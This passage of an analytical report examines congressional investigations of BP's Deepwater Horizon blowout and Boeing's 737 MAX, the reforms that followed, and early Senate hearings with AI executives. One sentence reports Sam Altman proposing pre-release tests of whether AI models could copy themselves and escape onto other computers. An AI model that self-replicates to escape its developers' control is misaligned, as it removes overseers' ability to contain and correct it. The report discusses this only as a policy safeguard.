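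The first was the design of the well. Drillers line a hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pump cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Gas can rise through that gap unless something blocks it. BP could run one long pipe from the sea floor to the bottom of the well, which left two barriers in the gap. It could also hang a shorter pipe inside the existing casing and connect a second one above it, which Halliburton said provided four barriers. A BP planning document from mid-April recommended the option with more barriers and warned that with the long pipe the cement was "unlikely to be a successful cement job". Another version of the document favored the long pipe, which BP chose. The alternative would have cost $7 million to $10 million more.

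The second decision concerned centralizers, attachments that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the gap around it evenly. BP had six on the rig. Halliburton's Jesse Gagliano ran computer models and recommended 21. A BP manager found 15 more in Houston and arranged to fly them out, but a colleague, John Guide, objected that they would take 10 hours to install. BP used six. BP engineer Brett Cocales wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". Gagliano then ran the model with seven and reported a "SEVERE gas flow problem".

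BP also decided against a cement bond log, a test that uses an acoustic tool lowered into the well to check whether the cement has stuck. A crew was on the rig to run it, but BP sent them home on the morning of the explosion. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken 9 to 12 hours, while cancelling it cost $10,000. One independent engineer the staff consulted called the decision "horribly negligent".

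The remaining decisions concerned drilling mud and a device called a lockdown sleeve. Mud is the heavy fluid that fills a well during drilling and holds back the gas. Pumping all of it up from the bottom before cementing lets the crew check it for gas and clear out debris. BP's plan called for this if conditions in the hole allowed, but the crew circulated only 261 barrels, a small fraction of the total. A full circulation could have taken up to 12 hours. The lockdown sleeve stops pressure from lifting the casing out of its seat on the sea floor. BP planned to install it after replacing some of the mud with much lighter seawater, but the well blew out before the crew did so.

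Hayward and the public could check much of this. The letter gave names, dates and prices, and the committee released 23 supporting documents with it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel plans to ask BP's Hayward about five key decisions*. The criticism also came from both parties. Burgess said that investigators had worked "in a bipartisan fashion", and he criticised the same choices about design and cement.

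But the letter's quotations were selective. An ellipsis replaced a sentence in Guide's email warning that the extra centralizers would add dozens of loose pieces that could come off in the well. Guide may have been wrong, but he was raising an engineering objection as well as complaining about delay. Cocales held his view because he would rather repair bad cement later than get the pipe stuck.

The letter was also less reliable on what caused the blowout. Later investigators concluded that the gas had come up inside the casing, through the cement at the bottom, rather than through the gap outside it. The extra barriers and the lockdown sleeve therefore mattered less than Waxman and Stupak had implied. No one established that 21 centralizers would have prevented the disaster. The five decisions also did not include the misread pressure test, which Waxman had revealed in May and which turned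 out to be one of the most important errors. The letter is strong evidence that BP's engineers knew of specific risks and chose faster or cheaper options, but weak evidence about which choice caused the 11 deaths.

### Hayward's testimony

Waxman had invited Hayward on 8 June and asked him to bring someone who could answer technical questions under oath (Waxman, 2010). Hayward also had the letter, which set out the questions in detail, and he had worked in the industry for 28 years.

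Hayward nevertheless told the subcommittee on 17 June that he "had no prior knowledge or involvement in the drilling of this well". He said he had heard of Macondo only in April, when the drilling team found oil. John Dingell, a Democrat, asked whether BP had made each of the five decisions to save time and money. Hayward replied that he had not taken part in them. The only sum he could recall was the $7 million to $10 million for the casing, which was in the committee's letter. Waxman asked for his opinion as an experienced oilman. Hayward said he would not draw conclusions until the investigations were complete, and denied that he was "stonewalling". When Diana DeGette, another Democrat, offered to swear in the technical expert he had brought, he said it would depend on the question, according to a transcript from CNN.

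Hayward's testimony did yield a few facts. Since the accident, BP had already changed how it tested blowout preventers and begun checking that staff had up-to-date training in controlling wells. He attributed these changes to what the company had learned so far. BP's internal investigation had identified seven areas of concern. Hayward conceded that the committee's letter raised legitimate concerns, but he argued that the long pipe was not unusual in the Gulf and had advantages for the well's long-term integrity.

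Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reviewed 30,000 pages from BP, including Hayward's emails, and found no sign that anyone had briefed him or the two senior executives responsible for exploration and production on the dangers at Macondo. Hayward had promised to focus on safety "like a laser" when he took over in 2007, according to the committee's *The Role of BP in the Deepwater Horizon Explosion and Oil Spill* (2013).

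BP drilled hundreds of wells a year, and no chief executive could have reviewed the centralizers on each. But a company can require that certain problems be reported to its chief executive. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, told the committee that at least one decision to stop work on a troublesome well had reached him. If Hayward truthfully described how little he knew, bad news about Macondo seems to have stopped far below him in the company.

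The choice of witness limited what members could learn from the hearing. The BP engineers who wrote the emails about Macondo did not testify, so members spent hours questioning a witness who could not explain them. At the Boeing hearing, by contrast, Muilenburg testified beside the company's chief engineer, who could dispute the documents on their merits.

Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, then drew attention away from the well by apologising to Hayward. BP had agreed at the White House the day before to set up a $20 billion fund for people the spill had harmed, and Barton called this a "shakedown". Republican leaders made him retract the apology within hours. BP announced Hayward's departure the following month.

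### The other companies' spill plans

Two days before Hayward appeared, another of the committee's subcommittees, chaired by the Democrat Edward Markey, questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and the American subsidiaries of Shell and BP. All five executives appeared voluntarily. The week before, the committee had asked each company for its plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf.

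Five oil companies' spill response plans for the Gulf of Mexico were each more than 500 pages long, and one contractor had written them all. Representative Ed Markey said their contents were 90 percent identical. Four plans discussed how to protect walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years, and three listed a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, agreed that the walrus passages and the dead expert's listing were an embarrassment.

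More seriously, the companies had promised far more than they could deliver. BP claimed in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, but a leak that officials then estimated at up to 40,000 overwhelmed the company. ExxonMobil's plan covered 166,000 barrels a day and relied on the same contractors and equipment. When Stupak asked how that could work, Tillerson admitted, "We are not well equipped to handle them," and explained that this was why the industry concentrated on preventing blowouts. His company's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media and nine on removing oil, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013).

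Tillerson had a reasonable defence of the copying in the oil spill response plans. Companies share boats and booms, so their plans should look alike, and the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, prescribed much of the content. But this defence made the regulator look worse, because it had approved a plan for the Gulf that covered walruses, which do not live there.

The other executives said they would not have drilled the well as BP did. Tillerson said ExxonMobil would have used a different casing and tested the cement. John Watson of Chevron would not have run the long pipe either, and Shell's Marvin Odum said his company would not have drilled such a well. Barton compared them to sports fans phoning a radio show after their team has lost. The executives had seen the committee's letter only the day before, and they had an interest in distancing themselves from BP because President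 Obama had suspended deepwater drilling and they wanted it to resume.

In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms for agency oversight, an alarm at one company had led the committee to patrol four others. A simple request for documents exposed a weakness in firms that had not had an accident. In July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a $1 billion joint system for containing deepwater blowouts. The system closely fit the weakness Tillerson had admitted to Stupak, so the hearing may have contributed to the companies' decision. But they had also spent three months watching BP fail to cap a well, and they needed to persuade the government to let them drill again.

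### The National Commission

In May 2010 President Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. It had six months from its first meeting to find the root causes of the disaster and recommend how to prevent and respond to future spills. None of its seven members was a serving legislator. The chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president.

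In June the House voted 420 to 1 to give the commission the subpoena power it lacked, but a Republican objection stopped the bill in the Senate. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said the lack of this power made conflicts between witnesses harder to resolve. His staff had to rely on the companies to cooperate, which they largely did, perhaps because other investigators could compel them to.

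Time and technical staff made up for some of this weakness. Much of the House committee's evidence about the cement had come from employees of Halliburton, which had mixed and pumped it and had good reason to blame BP. Bartlit's team asked Chevron's laboratory to test a similar mixture, which proved unstable. The team also found that Halliburton's own tests had indicated the problem before the blowout, which the committee's June letter had not mentioned.

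In its final report in January 2011, the commission concluded that the root causes were "systemic" and that a similar disaster might well happen again without major reform. It blamed management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and noted that Halliburton and Transocean served the whole industry. It also blamed the Minerals Management Service, which lacked expertise and had to collect revenue from the companies whose safety it regulated.

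The commission was more cautious than the committee about blaming cost-cutting. Bartlit said in November 2010 that he had found no instance of anyone making "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety". In its final report, the commission noted that many of the risky decisions had clearly saved the companies time and money, but it did not claim to know what the engineers intended. The commission's account fits the emails better than Waxman and Stupak's suggestion that BP repeatedly chose more dangerous options to cut costs. Engineers can gradually come to favor cheaper options without consciously weighing the savings against the risk to lives.

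The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, objected that the commission had judged an entire industry by one accident. The objection was reasonable about drilling, since BP's rivals said they worked differently and nobody had examined their wells as closely. But the June hearing had already shown that the whole industry was unprepared to respond to a spill.

### What Congress passed

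The committee turned its findings into a bill, the Blowout Prevention Act, which would have set minimum standards for blowout preventers, well design and cementing. The committee approved it 48 to 0 in July 2010. The House folded it into a broader bill, the CLEAR Act, which would also have removed the $75 million limit on what a company owes for the economic damage of a spill. The House passed the CLEAR Act 209 to 193 and, on the same day, voted 315 to 93 to protect offshore workers who report hazards.

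The Senate passed neither bill. Its Democratic leader, Harry Reid, withdrew his own spill legislation in early August because he lacked the votes. Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states opposed unlimited liability. The House bills expired at the end of the year, after Republicans had won control of the House. A safety measure that every committee member present had supported failed along with the contested provisions attached to it.

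The laws Congress enacted dealt mainly with money. A June 2010 law let the Coast Guard draw more from a federal spill-cleanup fund. The RESTORE Act of 2012 directed 80 percent of the civil water-pollution penalties from the disaster to the Gulf region. The new safety rules for offshore drilling came from the Interior Department, which already had the power to write them. In April 2012, the former members of the National Commission gave Congress a D for its response.

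### Misleading Congress about the flow

For several weeks, officials estimated that the well was leaking 5,000 barrels a day. Markey suspected that BP knew this figure was wrong. On 4 May 2010 David Rainey, BP's head of exploration in the Gulf, took part in a briefing for members of Congress and their staff. According to a court ruling in *United States v. Rainey*, prosecutors later alleged that he had failed to disclose some of what BP knew about the flow. At the June hearing, Markey confronted Lamar McKay, the head of BP America, with a confidential document from the first week of the spill that gave a range of 1,000 to 14,000 barrels a day. McKay replied that 5,000 was the official estimate and that BP had given the government all its data.

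In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, including one of obstructing Congress. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*, the company admitted that, through Rainey, it had withheld documents from the House and given it false and misleading information. It also admitted that he had manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller, while BP's engineers were producing much higher estimates. Government and independent scientists later concluded that more than 60,000 barrels a day had been leaking at the time. BP's statement, reprinted in eNews Park Forest's *Highlights of Resolution* (2012), described the offence more mildly, as concerning two communications to a member of Congress.

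BP agreed to pay $4 billion, mostly for matters other than the obstruction. In January 2013 a judge also put the company on probation for five years and required it to retain an ethics monitor "to ensure BP's future candor with the U.S. government", according to the Justice Department's *United States v. BP Exploration and Production, Inc*. The case for crediting Congress is stronger for this change than for most others at BP, because the company could not have obstructed Congress without a congressional inquiry. Even so, a court issued the order, and the securities regulator was separately pursuing BP for misleading investors.

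Prosecutors had less success against Rainey, whom Michigan Public (2015) described as the highest-ranking BP executive charged in connection with the explosion. A district judge dismissed the obstruction charge because the law refers to "any committee" of either chamber and Markey led a subcommittee. An appeals court restored the charge in June 2014, holding that the phrase includes subcommittees (Higginson, 2014). The ruling matters beyond BP because subcommittees conduct many investigations.

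The obstruction charge was dismissed again when the trial began in June 2015. Judge Kurt Engelhardt threw it out partly because Rainey's lawyers could not make Markey and others testify. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators from having to answer in court for their legislative work. *Congressional Gamesmanship Leads to an Acquittal in Deepwater Horizon Case*, published by Rainey's law firm, Steptoe, argues that congressional witnesses used this privilege selectively and so prevented him from presenting a defence. Days later a jury acquitted Rainey of the remaining charge, lying to federal investigators, and Engelhardt said he agreed with the verdict. The defence maintained that Rainey had made an honest estimate when there was too little information for an accurate one.

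BP had therefore pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress through Rainey, whom the courts cleared. The two outcomes are compatible because BP was settling many charges at once and no jury tested its admission about him. The case showed that false answers to Congress can be hard to punish in practice, because the legislators who receive them may have to give up their privilege and testify.

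## What later inspections found at Boeing and BP

After investigating Boeing, Congress ordered an outside inspection of the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organisation treat hazards and bad news. The order was part of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, three months after the House committee's final report. The inspectors found less change than Boeing had announced, and while they were finishing their work, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. Congress never ordered such an inspection of BP. The evidence about BP is thinner, and much of it comes from the company itself.

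### What the 2020 law demands of a manufacturer

In 2013 Boeing's employees played down the novelty of MCAS to avoid scrutiny. The Act now requires a manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. This requirement closely matches the committee's evidence, which is a good reason to give it some credit. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that the House's own bill already had a section on disclosing safety-critical information.

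The Act also protects the authorised representatives who check designs for the FAA. It bars supervisors from harassing or threatening them to influence their decisions, and from giving them other duties that conflict with the checking. This provision also closely matches an earlier problem, since many representatives had reported undue pressure in Boeing's 2016 survey.

A third provision of the Act requires aircraft manufacturers to adopt FAA-approved safety management systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. These systems are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging their severity and checking that the remedies work. The FAA's rule took effect only in May 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply.

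It is hard to say how much of the law came from the hearings. *House Report 116-579*, which accompanied the U.S. House bill, lists a December 2019 hearing on the FAA's oversight among those the committee used to develop the bill. The report also gives the view of the committee's Republicans, who credit expert reviews by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Transportation Department's inspector general and others. Both accounts can be right, because specialists had identified the flaws in certification and the investigation kept legislators interested long enough to act on them. Specialists also wrote thorough reports after Deepwater Horizon, but Congress passed no comparable safety law.

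Congress has since relaxed one part of the Act. That part barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

### An inspection by 24 outsiders

In section 103 of the Act, the U.S. Congress called for a 24-member panel to inspect Boeing. Seven members were government employees from NASA and the FAA, six came from labour unions, including unions for people who design and assemble airliners, and eight came from airlines and other companies with delegated powers. The other three were two independent engineers and a lawyer. By majority vote, the members could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so the government and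 union members could not pass one by themselves.

The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene the panel, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years later. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from the assembly line to the board.

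The panel's review covered ordinary work much more broadly than the House committee's two dozen official interviews, but readers can check less of it. Panel members signed non-disclosure agreements, so the report contains none of Boeing's proprietary documents. The panel relied mainly on qualitative judgement and gave few figures for how many employees held a given view. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

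### What managers said and what employees knew

Boeing's managers said the company put safety above all other priorities. The panel asked for evidence of this and found none in documents, surveys or interviews. Many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme. Boeing had launched a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager. That manager might also set their pay, and Boeing could assign managers to investigate reports from within their own chain of command. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns employees took to their managers.

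In 2021 Boeing moved the office that manages its authorised representatives away from its design engineers and business units, and the panel concluded that this reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them. But a representative who made an unwelcome decision could still suffer for it when managers set salaries or ranked employees for furlough. Some representatives had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

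Boeing could seldom show whether its reforms worked. It counted how many employees had finished their safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of its efforts to protect authorised representatives, the company provided none. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the 2022 annual bonus award for executives. In August 2023 Boeing replaced "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy with "safety is our foundation", although under the 2020 Act the FAA must require a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority.

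The FAA panel also compiled a timeline that helps show which changes could have resulted from the hearings or the Act. Boeing created Speak Up in 2019, before the Act existed, along with the board committee and the engineers' reporting line that Muilenburg described to Congress. It had promised the FAA a safety management system in a 2015 settlement, so the crashes and the hearings cannot explain why it started one. In 2022 Boeing appointed an ombudsperson for authorised representatives. It had promised this to shareholders who sued its directors in Delaware, although the appointment also fits the committee's survey evidence well.

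The inspection is Congress's clearest contribution, because no regulator, court or investor had ordered anything like it. It produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted all 53 in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a three-month-old Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at nearly 15,000 feet, about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries.

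Four bolts should have held the door plug in place. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair some rivets, and the next day someone closed it without the bolts. Boeing required a record when workers removed a part, but nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately, and the FAA for failing to make the company fix a problem that both knew about.

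The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the long history of that problem. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more situations in which workers did not need a record than in which they did. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA from 2018 to 2023, and employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024. Employees warned Boeing about the instruction, some of them through the channel the company had created after the crashes, but Boeing did not fix it in time.

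Boeing's safety management system should have dealt with a hazard like this. Boeing opened a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB called the safety management system immature. After the accident, investigators interviewed 15 people who worked on or supervised the 737 line. None could explain what a safety management system was, and most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. These interviews support the expert panel's finding with evidence from a different group of employees.

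Most of the workers the NTSB interviewed felt able to take concerns to a manager, and none reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The agency planned to survey Boeing's workforce in October 2024, but a seven-week strike prevented it, and the agency decided that answers collected after the strike would not reflect conditions in 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture and recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to do so.

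The accident also shows that a law written in response to one disaster may do less to prevent the next if the cause is different. The House committee had investigated how a dangerous design won approval, and the Act's most specific provisions deal with design approval. The door plug's design was sound as long as workers installed the bolts, and Boeing's next serious accident resulted from an error in the factory. The Act's main remedy for factory errors was the safety management system, which was taking longer to put in place than any other provision.

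### Calhoun before the Senate

David Calhoun, who replaced Muilenburg as chief executive, testified on 18 June 2024 before the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Two months earlier, the same subcommittee had heard testimony from Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer with concerns about the 787. Calhoun turned to face relatives of the crash victims and apologised. In his prepared statement, he called Boeing's culture "far from perfect". The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, asked how many people Boeing had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. Calhoun said it happened but could not give a number. Josh Hawley, who opened the Senate investigation of OpenAI two years later, asked Calhoun about his pay of nearly $33 million and why he had not resigned.

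The hearing did not cause Calhoun's departure, because he had announced in March that he would leave by the end of the year. Most of the changes to Boeing's factories also came too early for the hearing to have caused them. The FAA had demanded a comprehensive safety and quality plan after the accident, and Boeing delivered it in May. Boeing revised its instruction for removing parts on 12 June, six days before Calhoun testified. The prospect of a hearing may have hurried the company, but the FAA had much more leverage because it had barred Boeing from increasing monthly 737 production.

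Calhoun, as the person responsible, did face questions at the hearing about the expert panel's main finding. His answer on retaliation suggests that, after more than four years in the job, he did not have the figure he needed to tell whether employees could safely speak up.

### Grounding, prosecution and customers

Congress had little to do with Boeing's most important change to the MAX. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and allowed it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten MCAS and changed pilot training. Boeing had begun work on the software before the second crash. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid. The House committee publicised both issues, but the grounding forced Boeing to resolve them, because it could not deliver any MAX aircraft until the regulator was satisfied.

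In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion and improve its programme for preventing fraud. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put such a programme into effect. A new agreement in 2025 committed the company to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. A criminal case can therefore attach financial terms to a company's promises, which a committee can't do, but the first agreement lasted no better than Boeing's voluntary reforms.

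Boeing also faced pressure from its customers. The NTSB recorded that after the door plug accident, Alaska Airlines increased its inspections of its aircraft while Boeing was still building them and examined new deliveries more closely.

### Federal oversight in 2026

The FAA now trusts Boeing more than at any time since 2019. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again issue the final safety certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had taken this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA had issued the certificates in alternate weeks since September 2025, and that the FAA found the two sides were reaching similar results. This was a sensible test of the final check, although Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison. It could not show whether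 workers had recorded their repairs months earlier in production. The FAA also raised its limit on 737 production in stages, from 38 a month to 47.

Less encouraging news also came in the autumn, when *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. When the FAA proposed the fine in 2025, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The 2020 Act was meant to prevent this kind of pressure, which came about three years after the law took effect. However, the FAA detected it and acted, whereas in 2020 the House committee knew of no penalty over the faulty warning light.

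In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised the possibility that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). The door plug had also escaped inspection because a record was missing, though a missing record does not prove that the work was bad. In November Boeing also still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

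The Transportation Department's inspector general has also opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Legislators on the House and Senate transportation committees had requested an earlier audit, which the inspector general published in 2024. It found that FAA inspectors had not made sure that suppliers checked the first examples of new parts. A committee can keep up pressure after its own inquiry ends by asking a permanent auditor to look again.

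### BP's earlier hearings

Congress had already investigated BP once when the Macondo well blew out. In March 2006 a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, its oilfield in northern Alaska, leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP had not sent a corrosion-detecting device through that line since 1998, or through another main line since 1991. Federal regulators ordered inspections, which revealed more corrosion, and in August BP shut down part of the field.

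The House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned BP in September. The manager who had led the company's corrosion programme in Alaska invoked the Fifth Amendment and declined to answer. The committee's Republican chair, Joe Barton, who would apologise to Tony Hayward four years later, accused BP of indifference to safety. Bob Malone, the head of BP America, promised to replace the damaged lines and spend more on maintenance. BP also appointed a retired judge as an ombudsman for employees with safety concerns.

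Some of BP's changes lasted. The company replaced 16 miles of pipe, and its ombudsman's office still existed in 2010, when the same committee asked for the complaints it had received. Congress also passed a law in December 2006 that extended federal safety rules to low-pressure oil pipelines like the ones that had leaked. The law suited the problem well, though the regulator had already proposed similar rules in the week of the hearing. BP pleaded guilty to a water-pollution offence in 2007 and paid $20 million.

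A company can answer legislators' questions fully and still leave the same weakness in another department. BP fixed the pipelines the committee had asked about, but this did not prevent the blowout at Macondo, where a different part of the company was drilling. Similarly, the House had concentrated on design at Boeing, and the next accident came from production.

### BP's safety division and the offshore rules

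In September 2010 BP announced a new safety and operational risk division, which reported to the chief executive and placed its own specialists in BP's operations with the power to intervene. The new reporting line addressed a problem that the House committee had exposed in June, when it found that bad news about Macondo had apparently not reached the chief executive, Tony Hayward. BP already had a central safety department, which it had strengthened after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, but the new division had more authority. The hearing may have contributed to the change, as may BP's internal investigation, which reported three weeks before the announcement, and the disaster itself, which eventually cost BP about $65 billion.

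Later penalties made some of the reforms compulsory. The 2012 plea agreement required BP to accept an ethics monitor and an outside monitor of its deepwater drilling. That November, the Environmental Protection Agency barred the company from new federal contracts, which threatened its fuel sales to the military and its access to new drilling leases in the Gulf. The agency lifted the ban in 2014, after BP agreed to further independent audits.

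In October 2010 the Interior Department required all offshore operators to have safety management systems, which had been voluntary until then. Regulators had proposed a narrower version in 2009, and BP had objected that it was too prescriptive. According to the FAA panel, Boeing similarly told the FAA that year that companies should adopt such systems voluntarily and that the safety benefits for Boeing would probably be "small". It took fatal accidents to overcome this resistance in both industries.

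The offshore rules seem not to have originated in Congress, since the Interior Department had recommended stricter drilling standards to President Obama in May 2010, three weeks before Hayward testified. In 2013 the department gave any worker the right to stop dangerous work, and in 2016 it issued detailed requirements for blowout preventers and well design. The Trump administration loosened parts of the 2016 rule in 2019 but left most of it unchanged, and the Biden administration tightened some of those parts again in 2023. If the Blowout Prevention Act had passed in 2010, a later administration could not have removed its minimum standards without Congress.

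The containment system that four oil companies promised in July 2010 became a working organisation, the Marine Well Containment Company, which BP joined. It had equipment ready in early 2011 and deployed a device for capping a well on the sea floor in a 2012 exercise. Meanwhile, the regulator had required companies to show they could contain a blowout before it would let them drill in deep water. The June 2010 hearing exposed the gap in the industry's ability to contain a blowout, but the permit requirement better explains why the industry has kept paying for the equipment.

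Safety statistics can't show whether BP became safer. According to the company's annual reports, its most serious class of leaks and similar accidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013, then rose to 28 in 2014. The drop was large, but BP sold two big American refineries in 2013, which left fewer places where such accidents could happen. In 2022 a fire at a BP refinery in Ohio killed two workers. Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting executives were congratulating its crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. Companies lose control of offshore wells in American waters only a few times in most years, which is too seldom to show a trend at one firm.

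### What new chief executives changed

Hayward and Muilenburg both lost their jobs within two months of testifying, but neither case is good evidence that a hearing can force out a chief executive. BP announced Hayward's departure on the same day as a quarterly loss of $17 billion. Boeing's board had removed Muilenburg as chair in October 2019, before he testified. It dismissed him in December, after the head of the FAA complained about Boeing's unrealistic timetable for returning the MAX to service and the company decided to stop building the plane. Their poor performances in Washington probably made it harder for directors to defend them.

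The new chief executives at both companies could reorganise quickly. Bob Dudley took over at BP on 1 October 2010 and based bonuses in its operating businesses on safety alone for the rest of that year. Calhoun appointed Boeing's first chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. But both men were insiders. Dudley was a longtime BP executive, and Calhoun had sat on Boeing's board since 2009, throughout the development of the MAX. Hayward, whom Dudley replaced, had made his own promise about safety when he succeeded John Browne after Texas City and Prudhoe Bay.

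Boeing revised its instruction for removing parts 11 times under three chief executives, but the instruction was still confusing when someone closed the door plug without its bolts. Perhaps none of the three ever read it. Fixing it required middle managers to act on complaints from the factory, and replacing Muilenburg as chief executive did not make them do so.

Kelly Ortberg, who succeeded Calhoun in August 2024, came from outside the company. In June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said he had made many safety improvements but Boeing needed to do more (OPB, 2025). His arrival coincided with a production cap, weekly meetings between Boeing and senior FAA officials, and extra inspectors in the factories, so nobody can yet say how much of the improvement would last without those measures.

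## AI executives before the Senate, 2023 to 2026

Hayward and Muilenburg testified after people had died, and by then committee staff had read thousands of pages of their companies' documents. When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, no accident had forced him to appear and nobody had demanded his records. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and the senators mainly wanted to understand it.

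This kind of testimony is good evidence of the policies a company says it supports, and because it is on the record, anyone can compare the company's positions from year to year. It is poor evidence of what happens inside the company, because the executive chooses the facts and senators have little to check them against.

### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him, then revealed that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

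Altman agreed that governments needed to intervene. When Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license work on AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a check on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the hearing.

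Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing power used to build a model, but he preferred a test based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, small companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for more powerful future systems, so the proposal would have left OpenAI's existing products largely unaffected.

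The other two witnesses had reservations about this. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and she told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one might be needed. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and longstanding critic of the industry's methods, supported an agency but warned of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies control the rules. Large firms could afford to comply with heavy requirements that would keep small competitors out.

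Senators were friendly to Altman. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Altman got through some difficult subjects easily. Marcus complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its latest model, and added, "I guess Sam knows." Altman was sitting next to Marcus, but no senator asked Altman to describe the data. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked him to commit not to train models on musicians' work without their consent. Altman replied that the music software she had mentioned was a research release and not a product, and he never made the commitment. Blackburn had only her own experiments with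 ChatGPT to draw on, whereas DeFazio, at the Boeing hearing, could answer a reply like that by displaying a page from the company's files.

### Amodei's warning about biology

The July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

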